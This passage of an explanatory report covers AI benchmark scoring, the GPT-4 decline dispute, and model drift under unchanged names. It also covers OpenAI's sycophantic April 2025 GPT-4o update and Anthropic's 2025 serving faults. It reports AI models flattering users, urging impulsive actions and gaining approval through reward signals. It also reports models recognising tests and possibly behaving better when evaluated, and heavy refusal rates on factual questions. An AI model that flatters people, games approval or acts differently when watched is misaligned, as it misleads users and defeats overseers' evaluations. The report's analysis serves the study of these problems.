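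The order still changes with newer models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a harder version that Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on it, at 68%, but comes third on the penalised score (46), behind Gemini 4 Carbon (54) and Claude Opus 5.5 (48). The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 got 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would therefore beat Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty per wrong answer were below roughly 0.5.

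Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a fully correct one. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on the penalised score, which means it got fewer than half the questions right. A model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining more questions.

Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, tested their employer's RAG product and two others on 1,000 questions. They deducted 4 points per error, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%. Google's product was the most accurate, with 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's and 86.6% for CustomGPT.ai's. On the penalised score, OpenAI's led with 0.862, followed by Google's with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.767. Part of OpenAI's lead came from 18 questions that the supplied documents could not answer. The researchers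 counted any answer to these as an error, even a true one, because customers who buy such a product expect answers from the documents. Google's product answered them 98% of the time and OpenAI's 22%. Without that rule, OpenAI's would still lead, but only by about 0.87 to 0.85.

Some tests reward caution without deducting points for errors. Google scores SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, by the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on those attempted. This formula gives 0.30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 for o4-mini, OpenAI's original pair, which also reverses their order. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, plots that score against how often each model declines when it can't answer correctly. Two of the three leading models it compares nearly always guessed instead of declining.

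Other test makers have continued to score models by accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) opened the results of its FACTS suite with Gemini 3 Pro's score of 68.8%. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet declined to answer 45% of the questions in the part of the suite that tests models' own knowledge.

Since August 2026, the research group Epoch AI has encouraged guessing on its *SimpleQA Verified* by telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so plain accuracy depended on both what the models knew and how willing they were to answer. The models that Epoch AI retested had declined an average of 15% of the questions before the change, and declined under 1% after it. This is a sensible way to measure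 knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often a model will mislead someone who hasn't asked it to guess.

### Deriving the penalty from costs

The owner of one application can estimate how much harm a wrong answer would do there, which a general benchmark can't measure. The penalty is how much worse a wrong answer is than declining to answer, divided by how much better a right answer is than declining.

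Suppose that when the online shop's refund assistant declines to answer, a member of staff takes over at a cost of $5. A right answer costs almost nothing, so it saves $5. A wrong answer costs $45 on average in refunds the shop has to honour, complaints and lost customers. The penalty is (45 − 5)/5 = 8, so the assistant should answer only if the chance of being right is at least 8/9, or 89%.

The average may hide a difference between kinds of error. If a wrongly promised refund costs $70 and a wrongly refused one costs $20, the penalties are 13 and 3, so the assistant should be 93% sure before it promises a refund but only 75% sure before it refuses one. These dollar figures include only the shop's losses. A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses may lose the price of her headphones and never complain, so an owner who wants to treat her fairly should use a higher figure than $20.

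The penalty depends just as much on the cost of declining. At night, when no staff are available and some customers give up, declining might cost $15. If the average error still costs $45, the penalty falls to (45 − 15)/15 = 2 and the threshold falls to 67%.

These estimates will be rough, so it helps to work out the penalty at which a decision would change. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the shop's current assistant gets 900 right and 90 wrong and declines 10, while a more cautious version gets 840 right and 30 wrong and declines 130. At the daytime costs, the current assistant costs the shop 90 × $45 + 10 × $5 = $4,100 and the cautious one 30 × $45 + 130 × $5 = $2,000. The cautious version gets 60 fewer questions right and 60 fewer wrong, so it is cheaper at any penalty above 1. If a declined answer costs $5, a penalty of 1 corresponds to an average cost of $10 per error, so the team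 can choose the cautious version whether the true cost is $30 or $60.

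## The 2023 finding that GPT-4 had become worse

The choice of metric also affects whether a model seems to have declined since its last version. In early summer 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were convinced that it was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. On 18 July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported results that seemed to prove the users right.

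OpenAI offers developers dated copies of its models, called snapshots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The first version of their paper covered four tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The researchers counted 52% of GPT-4's programs as directly executable in March, but only 10% in June. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions (5%, down from 21%), a change OpenAI may well have intended. It did slightly better on visual puzzles.

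According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### Five hundred questions with the same answer

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. Without checking any of them, a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite" (not prime). If the test had equal numbers of primes and composites, either strategy would score 50%.

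Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and that only the answer each model usually guessed had changed.

In a later version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on all 1,000 numbers still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 did no better than chance, as the critics had said, but the March version did much better.

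The two teams got different results for the March version because they chose different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are even or end in 5. A program that checked only the last digit would have scored about the same on these numbers as the March GPT-4.

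| | Primes | Composites | Half of each | Random numbers (11% prime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 11% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 89% |
| Checks only the last digit | 100% | 67% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 73% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 89% |

GPT-4's scores on composites can be calculated from its scores on the primes and on the balanced set. The last column gives the estimated scores for numbers picked at random from the same range, of which only 11% are prime. The June version would score about 16 points higher than the March version on those numbers, even though it hardly ever recognises a prime. The change from March to June can therefore be a fall of 95 points, a fall of 33 or a rise of about 16, depending on the share of primes in the test.

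The match with the last-digit program shows that a balanced test may still not be hard enough to distinguish a real check from a crude one, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used that shortcut.

The prompts in the main test included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 gave replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four, the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 50.5%, so most of the March version's lead came from writing out steps. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change but doubted that the steps were real calculation. A typical March reply was a list of primes to try, followed by a statement that none of them divided the number, with no division shown. Some replies in the later paper do show a quotient for every divisor, with an occasional mistake.

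The paper's later version also has a test that is harder to pass by guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in short ranges. When the prompt asked for steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version answered "one" most of the time and was right about a third of the time, so a default answer can't explain the March score. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, so GPT-4 had not become worse at answering straight away. Its accuracy fell because it had stopped writing out the working it needed.

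### Correct code that would not run

For the code test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou took the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They asked for "the code only" and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. By June, GPT-4 was enclosing its code in marks that make a chat window display it as a block. These marks are not valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole reply.

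The judge ran its own tests on the code, so every reply that passed was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore not quite right to object that the researchers had checked only whether the code ran, and not whether it was correct. But a reply could fail either because its code was wrong or because correct code had extra marks around it, and the score didn't separate the two. In the later version, the researchers also removed the extra text and submitted the code again.

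| Snapshot | Passed as written | Passed after removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 had improved on the second measure, from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that rise is slightly less than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so it may be due to chance. The fall from 52% to 10% is about five standard errors.

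Chen, Zaharia and Zou still regard the change in formatting as a problem, and for some users they are right. If a company's software passes each reply straight to a Python interpreter, it would fail on nine in ten of these easy problems after a switch from the March version to the June one, even though most of the code was correct. The right score for this company is 10%, but 70% is more accurate for a programmer who copies code out of a chat window and might even prefer the new formatting. The company could strip the marks with a few lines of code, but only after someone had noticed the fault. Recording the score both with and without the marks stripped would help, because a fall in only the unstripped score points to formatting, while a fall in both suggests that the code itself has got worse.

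The same paper also covers an application for which GPT-4's formatting improved. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM applications, had an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent could read a reply only if the model formatted it in a particular way. The March GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but formatted it wrongly, and the agent returned an error. Between March and June, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. A developer using this agent would have concluded that GPT-4 had become much better.

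Strict scoring rules can also exaggerate trivial changes. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer.

The dispute has a close parallel among recent models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 300 instruction-following prompts 50 times each on successive OpenAI models. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Xu and Wu treat the strict score as the main one because, they argue, a reply that software can't read is as useless to it as a wrong one.

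They also found that averages hide changes in both directions. Under strict scoring, results became reliably worse on 13.3% of the same prompts and reliably better on 6.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard maths problems, but did reliably worse on 6% of them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had seen something similar in 2023 on a US medical licensing exam, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points but 12.2% of its answers changed.

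### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers repeat regularly, shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's behaviour to change between March and June while its capabilities stayed largely the same, and argued that everything in the first version of the paper was consistent with this.

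The later results mostly support the critics of this finding. With the extra text removed from its answers, the June GPT-4 solved at least as many coding problems as the March version, and it was about as good at counting happy numbers without written steps. However, nobody in this exchange showed that the June version could still count them well, which would have required a prompt that got it to write out the steps again. Neither a failure on one prompt nor the theory of fine-tuning is enough to show whether a model still has a capability.

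The difference may matter little to people who depend on a model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that users put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their task, and that a change in behaviour can make those prompts useless. It can also break software that customers already use. OpenAI kept each snapshot available for only a few months, so developers could postpone a change but not avoid it. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, the programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought that the lack of release notes might be more important. According to Scientific American, OpenAI acknowledged on 20 July 2023 that performance on some tasks might have got worse even though most of its metrics had improved.

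Willison thought users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, and there is now evidence that people do become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. It covers only models that had stayed the same, from May 2023, when the complaints about GPT-4 were spreading, to August 2024. Visitors voted "both are bad" 17.1% of the time on average, and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among returning visitors. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the better model of each pair kept winning the same share.

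The data don't include the text of the prompts, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the researchers' controls missed. Even so, a rise in complaints or bad ratings is weak evidence that a model has changed. Asking people to compare its answers with those of a fixed older model would be a better test.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different, so their study doesn't show whether a model can change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can occur under the same name. In "product drift", the name comes to refer to a different model. In "version drift", the provider changes how it delivers the same model.

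Product drift can be large and sudden. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electronic property of materials. GPT-4's error varied by 9%, GPT-3.5's by 19% and GPT-4o's by 43%. GPT-4o's error jumped on 20 November 2024, when OpenAI changed the model behind the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

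Companies that host other developers' models also make such changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, checked 53 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these occurred because the provider Together AI, according to its public changelog, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

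A larger study suggests that the risk depends heavily on the provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. One host, Nebius, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but would not give details. The method can detect even a tiny amount of extra training, so a detected change doesn't mean the answers got worse. An earlier study, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave different outputs from the weights Meta had released.

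Dated snapshots from the original developer seem fairly stable. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was one of the OpenAI endpoints without a detected change. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same snapshot one physics question 6,930 times between August and October 2025, and its average score showed no significant upward or downward trend. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) repeated 164 coding tasks on a dated GPT-5.4 snapshot after several months and found no strong evidence of drift.

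Tschisgale and Wulff report that the scores rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which explained about 20% of the variation. They suggest that providers may save computing power when their servers are busy. The evidence for these cycles is weak. They tested nearly 90 possible frequencies at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance, and six did. They also used only one question.

Chance complicates the shorter studies too. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on 16 models in the second half of August 2026, testing most of them daily. Scores moved from day to day and some models swapped ranks, but no model showed a consistent trend. The top two, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%, a gap of about one question, so they would probably swap places sometimes even if neither had changed. There was better reason to suspect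 a real change in an earlier trial in late July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to worsen within days and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. It suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but normal variation in the model's outputs could just as easily explain a single failure.

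To account for variation between runs, Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the same opinion survey. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers differed.

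## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and flattered users

In April 2025, ChatGPT users again complained that a model had got worse, and this time OpenAI agreed within days. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with real users, but it flattered people. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

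Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

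OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

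### How a reward for approval can produce flattery

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

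Invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses when the weight passes 3/7, or about 43%, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

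Training then magnifies the difference. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities, where β is how strongly training favours high rewards. If every answer that agrees with a user's mistake gets a reward d higher than every answer that corrects it, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^(βd). A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time when βd is 1 and 65% when it is 2. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 3% and 7%. The risk is therefore greatest where the model was already undecided. A reward that favours correction would make agreement less likely.

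This mechanism fits what happened, but OpenAI did not isolate the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse but has no evidence that it does so broadly. MIT researchers later found more general effects in other tests. Context from earlier conversations made four of five models more agreeable, and a stored user profile had the greatest impact, according to MIT News. A test that starts every conversation with a blank history would not detect these effects.

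### What each check measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so the scores could stay high while the model became more flattering.

The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user do direct harm, and also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Someone who wants an opinion on a bad business plan is not malicious, and praising the plan breaks no rule about dangerous content. OpenAI was extending its tests to hallucination and deception, but used those more to track overall progress than to block a release.

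Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The accounts are compatible if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but according to the second, people at the company had identified the problem as sycophancy before the release.

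The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of users on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed. These results were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs data, and a model trained to earn approval should do well in a test of approval whether or not its advice is good.

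OpenAI weighed these positive numbers against the testers' unease and released the update. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, some of its researchers were studying related problems, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A suitable measure was therefore possible but nobody had deployed one, so in Bajaj's terms the failure went undetected for an incidental reason.

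### User approval as a proxy

Thumbs-up clicks were a poor proxy for good advice in this case because their errors weren't random. Flattery itself raised the score. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real past conflict with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The published version (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human respondents did.

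A larger trial doesn't correct this kind of error. Suppose users approve of 60% of the old version's rated replies and 66% of the flattering version's. With 100 rated replies per version, the gap is less than one standard error, and the team would rightly ignore it. With 10,000 per version, the gap is almost nine standard errors, and the team would be nearly certain, wrongly, that the flattering version is better.

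Complaints are more informative than praise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, likewise thinks people click it out of frustration, while thumbs-up clicks may reward attempts to keep users engaged. A team can investigate complaints without treating a high approval rate as proof of quality.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users soon tire of, but less with flattery they keep enjoying. The fact that some participants wanted to return to a sycophantic model suggests that some people do keep enjoying it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Fortune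 (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. They are a small, self-selected group and may have valued the model's warmth more than its agreement, but a measure of loyalty could not distinguish between these two reasons.

Commercial pressure also favours such measures. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model introduced that summer wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

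### Blocking a release on an impression

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers' impressions. In hindsight that is right, but a rule that testers' impressions always win would have drawbacks. Lambert notes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and he estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. He also says the April version may have been a better assistant for most purposes, failing mainly at personal reflection and debate.

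The weight to give testers' impressions depends on how often testers are wrong, which OpenAI has not reported. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 good ones. Blocking every update that made them uneasy would prevent 4 bad releases but also block 19 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

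A company can often avoid this choice by delaying the release while it turns the testers' impression into a test. If testers think a model validates people too readily, they can write down what they mean by that and compare a few hundred replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. This takes days, and the GPT-4o testers had a starting point because they had already described the model's tone as the problem.

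OpenAI's new rule gives impressions more weight in launch decisions. The company now treats hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and it committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A ...". It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. The published rule doesn't specify how strong an impression must be to block a launch, so its effect depends on who makes the decision.

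### Sycophancy in later models

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March, one of those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The reporters' investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update, and they don't establish how much of the harm sycophancy caused.

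For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

The sycophancy score fell 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. If OpenAI used the same scoring for training and testing, part of that drop could reflect training to the scorer's criteria, just as the April version's approval ratings reflected its training. This makes the results from live use helpful. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's replies was 69% less common than in GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so readers can't work out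 how common sycophantic replies still were.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of the chat interface, also found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but that even the updated models showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

Other developers' models have not improved steadily either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was statistically reliable but small, and generation 3.0 was no better than 2.0. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 known behaviours of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown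 stronger. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because sycophancy can fall from GPT-4o to its successor and still rise across a wider group of models.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI has since built more of its tests from real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last reply, and has a candidate model write a replacement reply. Automated graders then look for known kinds of bad behaviour and search for new ones. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the share of bad replies is an estimate of how often users would encounter them after release.

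Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, then compared them with the actual rates. Across this and earlier releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. When a behaviour became much more or less common after a release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change better than OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

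OpenAI did this work partly because models increasingly recognise artificial tests. A model that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently with customers. In that case, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says, the relationship between evaluation and deployment could be invalid. GPT-5.2 classed real ChatGPT traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and replayed conversations 5.1% of the time. It classed traditional evaluations, which consisted mainly of synthetic examples, as tests almost 100% of the time.

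A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Within individual test environments, Apollo found no consistent link between that awareness and deception, though it could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than elsewhere. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model refers to being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in live traffic, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

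OpenAI attributes the April 2025 failure to missing and shallow tests, and there is no sign that test recognition caused it. Replaying conversations would have helped only if someone had graded the replies for sycophancy or an open-ended search had found it. With an accurate grader, 1,000 conversations per version would be enough to detect a rise in the share of sycophantic replies from 2% to 5%, a difference of more than three standard errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 categories for the same research programme, including emotional reliance, but none is called sycophancy.

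OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and that it currently replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show a new model drawing someone further into a false belief over several replies. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the sample leaves out conversations with file attachments and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Outsiders have no access to the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested the method on about 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024 instead. Their estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, but the errors were much larger for behaviour that involves tools.

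## Three serving faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

A model can give worse answers even when its developer has not changed it. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor replies, broken code and stray Thai or Chinese characters in English text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the problems to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. The company said it had never lowered quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

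A service with millions of users needs many copies of a model, running on different groups of servers. Software called a load balancer decides which group handles each request. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. Each kind needs its own optimisations, so a change that works on one may fail on another.

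| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September; 18 September on the last platform |
| Unsuitable tokens got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| The most likely token could disappear | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

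The postmortem gives two starting dates for the disappearing-token fault. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the fault as lasting from 26 August to 5 September.

### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, the load balancer mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which produced worse answers. The postmortem doesn't explain why servers configured for long texts did badly on short ones. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

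The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered one message, it would probably get the follow-up messages too. Suppose someone has ten conversations of 20 messages each while the load balancer misroutes 0.8% of requests. If it picked a server afresh for every message, that person would have an 80% chance of getting at least one degraded reply, but those affected would average only about two. If it picked once per conversation, the chance would be only 8%, but the fault would affect all 20 replies in a conversation. With sticky routing, most people would notice nothing while a few would get many degraded replies, which helps to explain why the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

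About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Customers who bought Claude through other companies were much less exposed. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A team could detect this fault without scoring any answers. If short requests are supposed to go elsewhere, the number that reach long-context servers should be close to zero, and an alert on that number would be ordinary infrastructure monitoring. But monitoring latency, traffic, errors and saturation doesn't include this count, so the team has to think of adding it.

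### Corrupted token probabilities

To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

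Rare corruption matters more in long outputs because each additional token is another chance for an error. Exact matching penalizes long outputs for the same reason. If one token in 10,000 is corrupted, about 5% of 500-token programs contain a corrupted token, and a single one can stop a program from running.

Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This kind of test takes little work because such characters are normally so rare. If a fault puts foreign characters into 1% of English replies, a check of 300 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one, without reference answers or an LLM judge. The test wouldn't find the syntax errors, which need a separate check, such as running the code through a parser.

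### A compiler fault that dropped the most likely token

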